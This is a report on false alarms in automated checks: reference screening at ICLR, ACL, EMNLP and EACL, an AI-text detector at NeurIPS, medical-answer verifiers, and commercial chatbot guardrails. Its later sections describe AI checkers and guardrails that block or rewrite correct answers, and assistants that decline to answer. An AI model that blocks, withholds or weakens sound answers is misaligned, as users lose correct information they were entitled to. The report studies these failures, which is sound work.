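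At ICLR, area chairs reviewed the flagged references first. The program chairs, who run the whole selection process, then checked all of them by hand, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal if their papers had been flagged by mistake.

ICLR received 19,525 submissions and desk-rejected 779 of them, meaning that it turned them down for breaking a rule, without judging their merits. Li and colleagues later collected 807 fabricated citations from 647 of the desk-rejected papers. Papers with invented references therefore made up about five in six of the desk rejections and about 3.3% of all submissions.

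At least 487 of the 647 papers have only one citation in that collection. The chairs may have stopped looking after finding one, but for many authors the outcome probably depended on a single reference.

### How many flags were wrong

ICLR does not report how many papers its program flagged wrongly, but a separate scan gives some idea. In December 2025, GPTZero ran its checker on 300 ICLR submissions. The checker flagged 90 papers, and human reviewers confirmed a hallucinated citation in 50. A conference that rejected all 90 based on the checker alone would have been wrong about 40 of them. The number could be higher, because Shmatko and colleagues describe the scan as finding 50 citations, not 50 papers, and some papers may have contained more than one.

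A checker that is accurate on single references can still flag many sound papers, because each paper has dozens of references it could misjudge. The 40 false alarms amount to 16% of the 250 papers without a confirmed hallucination. If each paper has 50 references, a false-positive rate of about 0.35% per reference would produce that many. Li and colleagues measured a rate of 37% for GPTZero's checker on test citations. That rate would flag nearly every paper, so either the test citations were much harder to check than those in real papers, or the company used a stricter standard for flags in its scan.

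GPTZero confirmed hallucinations in a sixth of the 300 papers it sampled, about five times the share of submissions that ICLR rejected for them. The difference has several possible explanations. GPTZero doesn't explain how it chose the papers, and it counts some altered author lists that ICLR may have tolerated. Authors also withdrew 5,042 submissions, some of which may have had bad references. ICLR's program may also have missed many invented references. Human checks could not have caught those, because people examined only the references the program flagged.

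### What each human check adds

An area chair usually knows the subject and may recognize a translated title or a technical report that no database lists. Program chairs see flags from the whole conference, so they can apply one standard for what counts as an "egregiously incorrect" reference, while area chairs working separately might disagree.

More reviewers should also mean fewer mistakes. Suppose a program wrongly flags 2,000 papers, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. If one reviewer decides, the conference rejects 100 sound papers. If two reviewers must agree, it rejects five, and if three must agree, it probably rejects none.

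This arithmetic assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Two people who search the same databases will miss the same obscure report, and the second may trust the first. An appeal is most useful in these cases, because the author may have a copy of the cited work.

The checks take a lot of volunteer time. If ICLR's program flagged 30% of submissions, as GPTZero's did in its sample, people had to examine about 5,900 papers. Kim and colleagues assume that each flag takes three minutes to check. At that rate, having three people check each paper would take about 880 hours in total, even if each paper had only one flagged reference. Much of that work would fall on the small number of program chairs.

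ICLR hasn't said how often the program chairs overruled an area chair or how many appeals succeeded. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether involving a third person was worth the time.

### Late rejections at ACL 2026

ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, screened papers much later. Authors first submit to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by several conferences, and then "commit" the reviewed paper to one conference. ACL Rolling Review has authors confirm on a checklist that they have thoroughly checked their references. Reviewers still found many references to nonexistent works, and the chairs rejected the submissions that contained them.

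ACL ran its automated check on the final, non-anonymous versions of accepted papers. ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026) identifies the program as WisPaper and credits its developer, Qi Zhang, with checking the papers. Program chairs and senior area chairs then reviewed every flagged citation. They confirmed that over 100 papers cited nonexistent works and rejected those papers. These were a little over 2% of the roughly 4,500 papers accepted for the main program and Findings, a companion publication.

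ACL had received 12,148 submissions, so waiting until the end reduced the number of papers to screen. But reviewers had already spent time on the papers that the chairs threw out, and some authors may have made travel plans. The program chairs now recommend checking references both at submission and in the final version.

After a meeting with the association's executive, ACL updated its statement to say that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Their authors lost their places at ACL 2026 but could submit the papers again. It's unclear whether the update reduced the penalty or only ruled out a faster alternative. ACL's statement doesn't describe an appeal procedure, although a wrongly confirmed flag would have harmed these authors more than most, since their papers had already passed peer review.

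### Narrower rules at EMNLP 2026

EMNLP announced tougher penalties in advance. Its call for papers, reproduced in LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (Hungary)*, warned that hallucinated citations could lead to desk rejection and make all of a paper's authors ineligible to commit their papers to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. GPTZero's software screened every reference, and area chairs, senior area chairs and program chairs were to check the ones it flagged. According to GPTZero, any unverifiable reference could be enough for rejection.

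In the end, EMNLP seems to have applied a narrower rule. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of EMNLP's August 28 statement, reports that the conference rejected 258 papers by 1,166 authors. Paperpal sells a reference checker. Each rejected paper had either at least one reference whose title does not exist, or at least three references in which half or more of the authors were wrong.

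The penalties were also milder than the call for papers had allowed. The 1,166 authors could not commit the rejected papers to EMNLP 2026. EMNLP recommended further limits in 2027 only for the 35 authors who had more than one paper rejected, and referred the cases to ACL's publication ethics committee. Paperpal mentions no appeals or reversals.

One of the NeurIPS citations on GPTZero's list refers to a real paper but omits two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it and names the wrong conference. GPTZero counts this as a hallucination. Under EMNLP's narrower rule, it would not be enough to reject a paper, because the title exists and the author errors affect only one reference.

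### Unverifiable and invented references

EACL, the European counterpart of ACL, has kept the broader wording for its 2027 meeting. GPTZero will again screen every reference, and the chairs will check the references it flags. EACL warns that the chairs may reject a paper with "any unverifiable reference", and that all its authors may be ineligible to commit their papers in 2027 and 2028. The word "may" leaves the chairs some discretion. EACL's policy doesn't mention an appeal.

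A reference that cannot be verified may still be real. EACL describes GPTZero's task as detecting references that do not exist in academic databases, but Shmatko and colleagues say that a citation flagged by their own tool is not necessarily a hallucination, since it may refer to an archival document or an unpublished work. Li and colleagues give doubtful cases a "potential" verdict, which they also use for blog posts, code repositories and forum threads.

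The chairs can confirm only that they did not find a work, so they have to decide when they have searched enough. If a paper supposedly appeared in a well-known conference's published proceedings, failing to find it is nearly proof that it doesn't exist, because the chairs can check the table of contents. Failing to find an old technical report is much weaker evidence. EACL could reduce the risk of a mistake by asking authors for a copy of the work before rejecting a paper, but its policy includes no such step.

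A false reference may also have been meant to cite a real work. After GPTZero published its NeurIPS list, one research team explained that a mistake had occurred when it generated a reference, and supplied the one it had meant. The real paper had the same first author but a different title and different coauthors. This explanation makes deliberate invention less likely, but EMNLP would still reject the citing paper under its rule, because no work with the cited title exists.

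| Conference | Grounds for rejection | Papers rejected | Further penalty | Appeal described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | A confirmed hallucinated reference | At least 647 | None reported | Yes |
| ACL 2026 | A citation of a nonexistent work | Over 100, all previously accepted | None; normal resubmission | No |
| EMNLP 2026 | One nonexistent title, or three references with at least half the authors wrong | 258 | Limits for 2027 recommended for 35 authors | No |
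| EACL 2027 | Any unverifiable reference | Not yet known | Possible bar on all authors in 2027 and 2028 | No |

Penalizing every author has some logic, since each puts their name to the whole paper. GPTZero describes the responsibility as shared by all of them. The penalty could also encourage coauthors to check a bibliography they might otherwise leave to one person. But it makes a false alarm much more harmful. EMNLP's rejected papers averaged about 4.5 authors, so one wrongly confirmed flag under a similar policy could bar four or five people from a conference for two years.

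Depending on how the chairs interpret it, EACL's ban could cover everything the authors write or, as at EMNLP, mainly the rejected paper. Under the broader interpretation, the chairs should be very sure that a reference is invented before they act. For example, if wrongly banning a team is 50 times as bad as letting an invented reference through, they should be more than 98% certain.

### An AI-text detector at NeurIPS 2026

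The position paper track at NeurIPS 2026, which takes papers that argue for a point of view, screened for AI-generated text rather than invented references. It required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. To enforce this, the chairs used Pangram, a detector that divides a paper into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so a paper with no errors can still fail.

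NeurIPS (2026) reports that the chairs rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without the usual right of appeal. For 77 of them, a score of at least 90% was enough. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had a further reason for rejection, such as an author with another rejected paper. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or not declared it.

Another 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until June 15 to show that they had followed the policy. They had to supply a version history with a draft from before they used AI, and an analysis showing that the AI edits added no new substance. The chairs argued that authors should bear the burden of proof, because the research community should not have to do the work of making finer distinctions.

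The chairs tested the detector, chose cautious thresholds and planned to review the evidence that authors sent in. But they don't describe anyone reading the 77 papers before rejecting them, so those decisions seem to have been based on the score alone.

The chairs' tests were reassuring but small. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored 50% or more, which shows that the detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI text. But the authors most at risk of a false alarm are those who used AI for permitted copy-editing. The chairs tested permitted uses on passages from ten papers and got no flags, but with a sample of ten, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. A paper reaches 90% only if many of its passages are flagged, which gives authors some protection, but someone who edits every passage the same way could trigger the same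 mistake throughout.

Human reviewers also have less evidence to check when a flag concerns authorship. A chair who finds the cited work can clear a flagged reference in minutes, but no search can establish who wrote a sentence. The best evidence is usually in the author's own drafts, which the 178 rejected teams had no ordinary opportunity to show. ICLR used the same kind of detector much more cautiously. When two detectors both flagged a peer review as entirely AI-written, ICLR told the area chair, who considered the flag as one aspect of the review's quality.

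## Why checkers flagged correct medical answers

A conference chair can usually check a flagged reference by looking for the cited work. Checking a flagged medical answer is harder, because someone has to decide whether a sentence agrees with a guideline whose recommendations each apply to particular patients. Most evaluations skip this check and count every flag as a hallucination. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked the flags by hand and found that fewer than half were right.

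The team built 160 questions on four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), 100 of them based on published patient cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered without access to the guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and labeled each one supported, refuted or unverifiable based on the five guideline passages most similar to it. Each "refuted" label counts as a flag. The team ran four variants of this checker three times each. The variants differed only in how they divided and searched the guidelines. The first round of checking produced 606 flags.

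### Four reasons for a flag

The variants and repeat runs often flagged the same claim, so the 606 flags concern only 160 distinct claims.

| Category | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| Cross-source: another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 18 |
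| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

One kind of true hallucination overstates the strength of a recommendation. Some answers described treatments as recommended outright when the ESC guidelines list them only as treatments that doctors should consider.

Verifier errors are the clearest false alarms. The checker must determine from five short passages whether a passage concerns the same kind of patient as the claim, and whether two wordings or units mean the same thing. A cut-off from the wrong section can seem to contradict the claim. When Masimov and colleagues restricted the search to the guideline and section that each question came from, precision rose only from 46.8% to 50.6%, and a doctor's question won't always specify a section.

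In the cross-source cases, the checker treated claims as contradicted when the passages did not address them. Under its instructions, it should have answered "unverifiable" because the passages did not contain enough to judge.

Whether version mismatches are false alarms is more debatable. If an old edition sets a cut-off at 50 and the current one sets it at 55, an answer that gives 50 was once correct, but a doctor who wants current advice would be glad of the flag. Counting these as correct flags raises overall precision from 47% to 53%. Counting the cross-source cases as well raises it to 61%, and the remaining 39% of flags are verifier errors.

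Some of the labels could be wrong. Baghirli, a practicing internist, reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the team had provisionally marked as true hallucinations, confirmed 59 and moved three to the cross-source group. The claims marked as verifier errors did not get the same review, so a real hallucination among them could have gone unnoticed. Given the same passages, GPT-5.4 also refuted the claim in 113 of the 235 verifier errors. If all 113 were real hallucinations, precision would be about 66%. But many are more likely to be mistakes that both models made, since the models come from the same company and read the same five passages.

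The checker's precision was low in large part because few of the claims were wrong. It accepted 14,274 claims, and Baghirli's blind review of 100 of them led to an estimate that 3.2% were wrong. On those figures, about 5% of all the judged claims were wrong, and the checker flagged only about 2% of the correct ones. These results are rough because the 3.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.7%.

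### Wrong numbers

Of the 59 distinct true hallucinations, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted cut-off or dose. Another 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it does not contain.

The errors the checker missed were of the same kind. Two answers put the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode (a burst of fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers) at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. A patient with a recorded rate of 172 would meet the guideline's definition but not the answer's. Another answer left 130 out of the target range for systolic blood pressure. Such sentences don't look wrong, and a doctor who trusted one could make a different treatment decision.

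Making the checker more reluctant to flag could reduce false alarms, but the checker was already missing many errors. In a single run, each variant caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 true hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the errors may not have been present in every run.

Masimov and colleagues suggest using a separate program to compare the numbers in a claim and its source, along with the verbs used to make recommendations. They think it would have caught four of the five errors that Baghirli found among the accepted claims. The program would need to handle differences in format, which caused most of the false alarms in the company finance test.

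### When several checks agree

Agreement among the four variants helps to identify real hallucinations only when it is unanimous. All four flagged 55 of the distinct claims, and 31 of those (56%) were real hallucinations. The share was 26% (13 of 50) for claims flagged by only one variant, 23% for those flagged by two and 35% for those flagged by three.

A program that acted only on unanimous flags would still be wrong about 24 of the 55 claims it flagged, and it would miss 28 of the 59 true hallucinations. The variants search the guidelines differently but use the same model to judge what they find, so if that model misreads a claim, all four may flag it.

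Checking the flags with a different model helps more. GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 correct flags. Requiring both models to refute a claim would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but would also have lost the other 50 correct flags.

False alarms mattered more here because the program rewrote whatever it flagged, up to three times. Of the 75 distinct claims flagged through verifier error, 15 became wrong when rewritten. When a sentence was already correct, the writing model could satisfy the objection only by changing or weakening it.

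Masimov and colleagues report real errors in 1.7% of the final answers. That figure counts only claims the checker was still refuting at the end, so it leaves out errors the checker had accepted. Their blind review suggests roughly one accepted error for every four answers.

### Omissions and refusals counted as hallucinations

Some false alarms come from the definition of hallucination a checker uses. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) found no agreed definition of the term in medicine. Only five of the 21 publications they reviewed were empirical studies.

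*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) gives an example of how this can affect a test. MAM-AI is a prototype assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device and answers questions from 87 guideline documents. To choose its language model, Ren gave each candidate the right guideline passages for 2,989 questions and tested whether the answers contained only information from those passages.

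The first checker was Lynx, a model that the company Patronus built to detect hallucinations. It labels each answer pass or fail. Ren puts its precision between 0.36 and 0.57, so at the low end nearly two in three flags were wrong. Lynx failed many answers for leaving something out or declining to respond. Either fault could harm a patient, but an answer that leaves something out has not invented anything.

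Ren therefore had GPT-5 re-read every answer that Lynx failed and sort it by cause. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. These are the results for Gemma 4 E4B, the small Google model that Ren chose, before and after a change to its instructions:

| Main fault in the flagged answer | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the passages | 51 | 44 |
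| Adds something the passages do not support | 28 | 55 |
| Leaves something out | 63 | 26 |
| Declines to answer | 27 | 7 |
| Total | 169 | 132 |

The revised instructions told the model to give practical advice before referring the patient to a doctor. Lynx's flags fell by 22%, but the number of hallucinated answers rose from 79 to 99. Anyone tracking only the flags would have concluded that hallucinations had become rarer.

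The table leaves out a few unclear cases. Its counts give a precision of about 47% under the original instructions and 75% under the revised ones, higher than most of Ren's stated range. Ren's lower figures may come from a separate validation sample.

### What a second reading can recover

A second reading can clear false alarms with little extra work. With the revised instructions, GPT-5 had to re-read fewer than 5% of Gemma's answers.

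But hallucinations that Lynx passed never reach GPT-5. To estimate how many there were, Ren gave GPT-5 a sample of 50 passed answers for each combination of model and instructions. This raised the estimated share of hallucinated answers from 3.3% to 23% for Gemma with the revised instructions, and from 1% to 96% for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, with the most detailed instructions.

Ren considers these estimates unreliable because long answers often include sound medical detail that is missing from the three supplied passages, and GPT-5 counted that detail as unsupported. This explanation is plausible, but under Ren's rules the same detail counts as a hallucination if Lynx also fails the answer. The 3.3% is therefore best read as the share of answers that both models flagged, and the full share of unsupported answers is probably higher.

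A second reading also can't resolve contradictions in the source. Ren traced 16 of the failed answers that GPT-5 had counted as hallucinations to guideline passages that contradict one another. An answer that follows one passage will conflict with the other, however many models read it.

The second reader may be wrong too. In another test, on cases written by nurses in Kenya, a different judge marked Gemma's answer about a young child choking on a coin as dangerous. The answer advised back blows, chest thrusts and calling for help. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the flag and concluded that the advice was correct first aid. Ren, who has no clinical training, leaves the question to clinicians.

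### Five judges and no expert

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem on a larger scale in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They trained two small models on synthetic cases to coach dental hygiene students, then had five language models judge 200 responses from each coach. One of the criteria was whether the response presented an invented or unsupported claim as fact.

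| Judge | Flagged, Qwen coach | Flagged, Granite coach | Flags shared with at least one other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14.0% | 11.5% | 96% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 81% |

Flag rates ranged from 3.5% to 39% across the study, and from 4.5% to 39% when checkers judged the same responses from the Qwen coach. On those responses, GPT-6.1 Sol raised 78 flags and Granite-4.2-30B raised nine. If all 78 were real hallucinations, Granite caught at most 12% of them. If only Granite's nine were real, at most 12% of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags were correct.

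No dental expert had graded the responses, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strictest judge, raised 39 flags that no other judge shared. These could be false alarms or errors that the others missed. Granite looks too lenient, since it passed 79 responses that at least two other judges had flagged. But agreement between judges is weak evidence, because in the cardiology audit two models agreed on 113 flags that the human reviewers had rejected. DeShong and colleagues plan to include the unshared flags in a future expert review.

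### Checkers that agreed with clinicians

Other medical studies have reported much better results. The best known, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a checker of the same name could verify summaries of hospital stays against the patient's own records. The checker retrieves relevant facts from the clinical notes, and a language model decides whether they support each statement. For comparison, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labeling each one.

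Pairs of clinicians checking AI-written summaries gave the same label to 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences. VeriFact matched the clinicians' combined verdict on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact performs as well as an individual clinician, and suggest it may do better.

The comparison somewhat favors VeriFact. The combined verdict is a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than another clinician's first opinion. VeriFact's figures also come from the settings that performed best on the same data.

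A more serious limitation is that most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, and clinicians easily agreed about those. Agreement fell to 34% on claims in these summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", which is about what one would expect if nearly every such case split two to one. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that clinicians agree about the claims a checker is likely to flag. Whether a flag counts as a false alarm may depend on which clinician reviews it, and the cardiology audit relied on only one clinician.

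VeriFact shows two more ways a correct statement can fail a check. The first is a badly split sentence. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they showed no sign of three conditions, including an infection around the eye. When the program split the sentence, it produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which makes no medical sense. The second is missing evidence. Doctors who wrote their own summaries had talked to patients and read notes that were not in the database. On their text, VeriFact agreed with clinicians only 79% of the time about whether the records supported a claim.

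Newer work also shows that results depend on the human standard used. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026) compared a panel of language models with experts on summaries of cancer research. When four models had to accept a fact, agreement with the expert panel reached 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.36 to 0.43. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. In the 13 studies they compared on this measure, median agreement between model judges and experts was 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

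The strongest contrary evidence on false alarms comes from Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Their checker works much like the one in the cardiology audit, but on cancer and neurology questions. Human raters with medical training assessed its verdicts on four sets of answers:

| Set of answers | Precision | Recall |
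|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the checker | 66% | 78% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 100% | 47% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumor board | 85% | 46% |
| Neurology | 86% | 52% |

The perfect precision is based on few flags, since the checker found something to correct in only about seven of that set's 60 answers. The 85% figure for real cases is more informative because the checker changed 32 of the 40 answers. One medically trained scientist, supervised by a physician, rated those 40 answers.

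Several differences could explain why this checker raised fewer false alarms. The writing model was given guideline passages, so it was less likely to follow an old edition. The checker also treated the question as a source, which stopped it from flagging details about the patient just because no guideline mentions them. It also used GPT-4o, a larger model than the one in the cardiology audit.

The checker's prompt also affected how often it flagged correct facts. With no worked examples in the prompt, the checker had a precision of 95% and a recall of 44%, while adding four examples lowered precision to 61% and raised recall to 78%. Vladika and colleagues chose the version with examples because they considered misses worse than false alarms and expected the rewriting step to dismiss the false alarms. Rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged facts false in the tumor board cases, but none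 in the other three sets.

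## Chatbots that block or rewrite answers automatically

In the medical studies, researchers could read an answer before and after a checker changed it. A commercial chatbot replies within seconds, so a checker placed between the language model and the user has to act before anyone can review what it flagged. It can block the answer, correct it, have the model rewrite it or attach a warning.

Developers can use ready-made checkers of this kind. OpenAI Guardrails is a code library for applications built on language models. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Azure's groundedness detection are part of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. HaluGate is part of vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program that directs each request to one of several language models.

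| Tool | What it scores | Who sets the threshold | Default action | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Confidence that the answer contains a contradicted or unsupported claim | The developer | Block | Whatever the application shows after an error |
| Amazon Bedrock | Support from the source, and relevance to the question | The customer | Block | A message the customer wrote |
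| Azure | Grounded or ungrounded | No adjustable threshold described | Report the verdict | Whatever the application shows |
| HaluGate | Each word or piece of a word in the answer | The operator, with preset values | None until switched on | Depends on the action chosen |

### Thresholds and defaults

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a check that searches the developer's own documents for evidence about an answer. A language model then gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer contains a claim the documents contradict or don't support. OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 and raising it to avoid borderline flags. OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains that a flag raises an exception, an error signal that the application receives in place of the answer. The developer decides what happens next, and can also turn off the exception and handle flags another way.

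By default, the user waits until every check has finished, and the system blocks any answer that the checker flags. Developers can instead stream the answer, showing words as the model produces them, but OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that offending text may then appear briefly before the check stops it. If the check itself fails to run, the answer goes through unless the developer has chosen a stricter mode, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*.

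Amazon's tool can block statements that are true and grounded in the source. In an example from AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a user asks for the capital of Japan and the chatbot replies that London is the capital of the UK. The source supports the reply, but the reply's relevance score is low, so the tool would treat it as a hallucination. The AWS customer running the chatbot sets the thresholds for grounding and relevance and writes the message that replaces a blocked answer. Users learn that the tool withheld something only if the customer says so in that message.

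The tool has two versions, Classic and Standard, and customers who don't choose one get Classic. Classic lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. AWS says Classic does not support conversational uses, so a developer who adds the check to a chatbot and keeps the default is running the wrong version. Standard supports conversational uses, but a customer who later updates the settings without naming the version goes back to Classic.

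For conversation on Standard, AWS also suggests a starting threshold of 0.7, but its score means nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. OpenAI's tool blocks an answer only when the checker's confidence that it is wrong is fairly high, whereas Amazon's blocks any answer that does not score fairly high for support. If both scores were true probabilities, OpenAI's setting would suit a developer who considers a false alarm 2.3 times as bad as a miss, and Amazon's would suit one with the opposite view. Neither company presents its scores as calibrated, so developers have to test the thresholds on their own answers.

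Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives developers less control over the verdict. They adjust the tool's sensitivity by choosing a domain (medical or generic) and a task (summarizing or answering questions). An optional feature also returns a corrected text. Microsoft announced it in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024) and still labels it a preview. If an application shows only the corrected text, users can't tell that the model first wrote something else.

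One of Microsoft's examples shows how a correction could go wrong. A customer asks for the current interest rate, and the chatbot answers 5%. The source gives a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024, so the tool changes the answer to 4.5% and leaves out the date. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the tool has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one that matches the source. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources up to date. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft said when it introduced the feature that correction doesn't guarantee perfect results.

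### HaluGate's second stage

HaluGate first decides whether a question needs a factual check. A request for a poem skips the check, which saves computing time and avoids flags on invented details that the user asked for. vLLM, the project behind HaluGate, puts the share of requests that don't need the check at about 35%, while its later paper *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) puts it at 40 to 60%.

For factual questions, a small classifier compares the answer with the context (documents or data the model received from other software) and marks the parts that the context doesn't support. In vLLM's example, a database lists the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 meters, but the chatbot says the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 meters tall. The classifier should mark "1950" and "500 meters".

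This classifier is not accurate enough to use alone. vLLM reports that a third of the classifier's flags are false alarms and that it misses nearly half of the hallucinations. HaluGate therefore passes each flagged phrase to an entailment model, which compares it with the context again. HaluGate drops the flag if the context supports the phrase and records an error if the context contradicts it. If neither is clear, it keeps the flag and labels the phrase unverifiable. If the classifier had also flagged "Paris, France", HaluGate should have dropped the flag after this second check, because the database gives that location.

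The second stage rereads only what the first one flagged, so it can't recover misses. Even if it worked perfectly, the two stages together would pass nearly half of the hallucinations. It can also discard correct flags. Some false alarms will remain, because a true detail missing from the context, such as the tower being made of iron, would count as unverifiable. vLLM suggests that operators could block only contradictions, which would let such details through. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the two stages combined, so it is unclear how much the second one helps.

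When HaluGate flags an answer, it can block the answer, insert a warning in the text, add a header, or only log the flag. A header is a line of data sent with the answer, which users don't see unless the application turns it into a warning. vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection* recommends blocking for high-stakes applications, but the project's own examples use milder actions. vLLM Semantic Router's *TruthLens* (2025), a design proposal, adds only a header to flagged medical answers and a visible warning to flagged financial ones. The example in a more recent guide, vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination*, also annotates flagged answers.

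*TruthLens* also proposes regeneration, in which the program would send a flagged answer back to the model with the context and a list of the doubtful phrases, up to three times by default. According to the proposal, a model that lacks the right information may add new errors. A false flag can also lead to new errors, as it did in the cardiology audit.

### From a balanced test to ordinary traffic

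OpenAI tested its checker on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 of the companies' financial filings as the source. Half of the statements were hallucinated. When the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 80% of these, 80.6% of its flags were correct.

These two figures imply a false-positive rate of about 19.3%. Catching 80% of 150 hallucinated statements gives 120 correct flags. If those are 80.6% of all flags, there were about 149 flags, including 29 false alarms among the 150 sound statements.

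Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them hallucinated, and that the checker's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The checker would block 40 of the 50 hallucinated answers and 183 of the 950 correct ones, or nearly one in five. Only 18% of the blocked answers would be hallucinated.

Measured prevalence varies a lot around 5%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI judges labeled 6.3% of 19,390 chatbot turns in simulated business support as ungrounded. The share ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% for GPT-5.2. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial systems that answer from documents and found that about 2% of their answers were wrong even though they had retrieved sources. At the other extreme, *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that 21.9% of answers from a Korean financial service were hallucinated. This is what the precision of OpenAI's checker would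 be at each of these rates:

| Setting | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | 50% | 81% |
| Korean financial service | 21.9% | 54% |
| Simulated business support, all models | 6.3% | 22% |
| Example above | 5% | 18% |
| Wrong answers despite retrieved sources | 2% | 8% |
| Simulated business support, Claude Opus 5 | 1.7% | 7% |

The checker's precision falls as the model writing the answers improves, so if a developer switches to a better model but keeps the same checker, a larger share of the blocked answers will be correct.

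The test was probably easier than ordinary traffic, because its hallucinated statements were clearly contradicted or completely unsupported, and some of the sound ones made no factual claim that could be wrong. Precision also dropped to 72.2% when OpenAI enlarged the document collection from 3 to 105 megabytes. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated, that precision would be about 12%. But the newest model in the test was GPT-5, and later models may raise fewer false alarms. If recall stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 19.3% to about 4% for most blocked answers to be hallucinated.

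Developers can't simply read the right threshold off these results, because OpenAI doesn't report which threshold produced them. *TruthLens* offers a formula instead:

τ = 1 / (1 + λ(1 − π)/π),

where τ is the threshold, λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and π is prevalence. But the formula has the effect of prevalence backwards. If the two errors are equally bad and prevalence is 5%, it gives a threshold of 0.05, so the checker would flag almost anything because hallucinations are rare. A calibrated score already takes prevalence into account, and the threshold should be 0.5. For a score calibrated on a test set that is half hallucinations, the threshold should rise to 0.95. The proposal's recommended range for customer support, 0.6 to 0.7, evidently doesn't come from its formula.

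### The argument from speed and volume

The argument for letting a checker act alone despite these errors is that human reviewers are too slow. By vLLM's estimate, a language model takes 5 to 30 seconds to write an answer, and HaluGate typically adds about a tenth of a second. OpenAI's check is much slower, with a median of 7 seconds for the default model, and one check in 20 takes more than 43 seconds. Few users would wait even 43 seconds for a human reviewer to reach their question.

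Reviewing every flag by hand would also take a large staff. At the rates in the example above, a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a day would produce about 22,300 flags. If each took three minutes to review, as Kim and colleagues assume for citations, the work would take 1,115 hours a day, or about 140 people working eight-hour days. Microsoft gives reducing manual review as one reason to use automatic correction.

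Companies can still have people review a sample of conversations afterward. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose developers have people read live conversations after a new version passes its first trial with customers. The developers accept the version if fewer than 5% of the reviewed segments contain a critical error. This review can stop a bad version from staying in use, but it comes too late to help the customers in those conversations.

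The other argument for automation is that a blocked answer does less harm than a rejected paper, because the user can ask again. In the 1,000-answer example, a single automatic retry would cut the number of sound answers lost from 183 to about 35 if each check were independent. But checkers often repeat their mistakes, as the one in the cardiology audit did, so a retry would probably save fewer answers than that.

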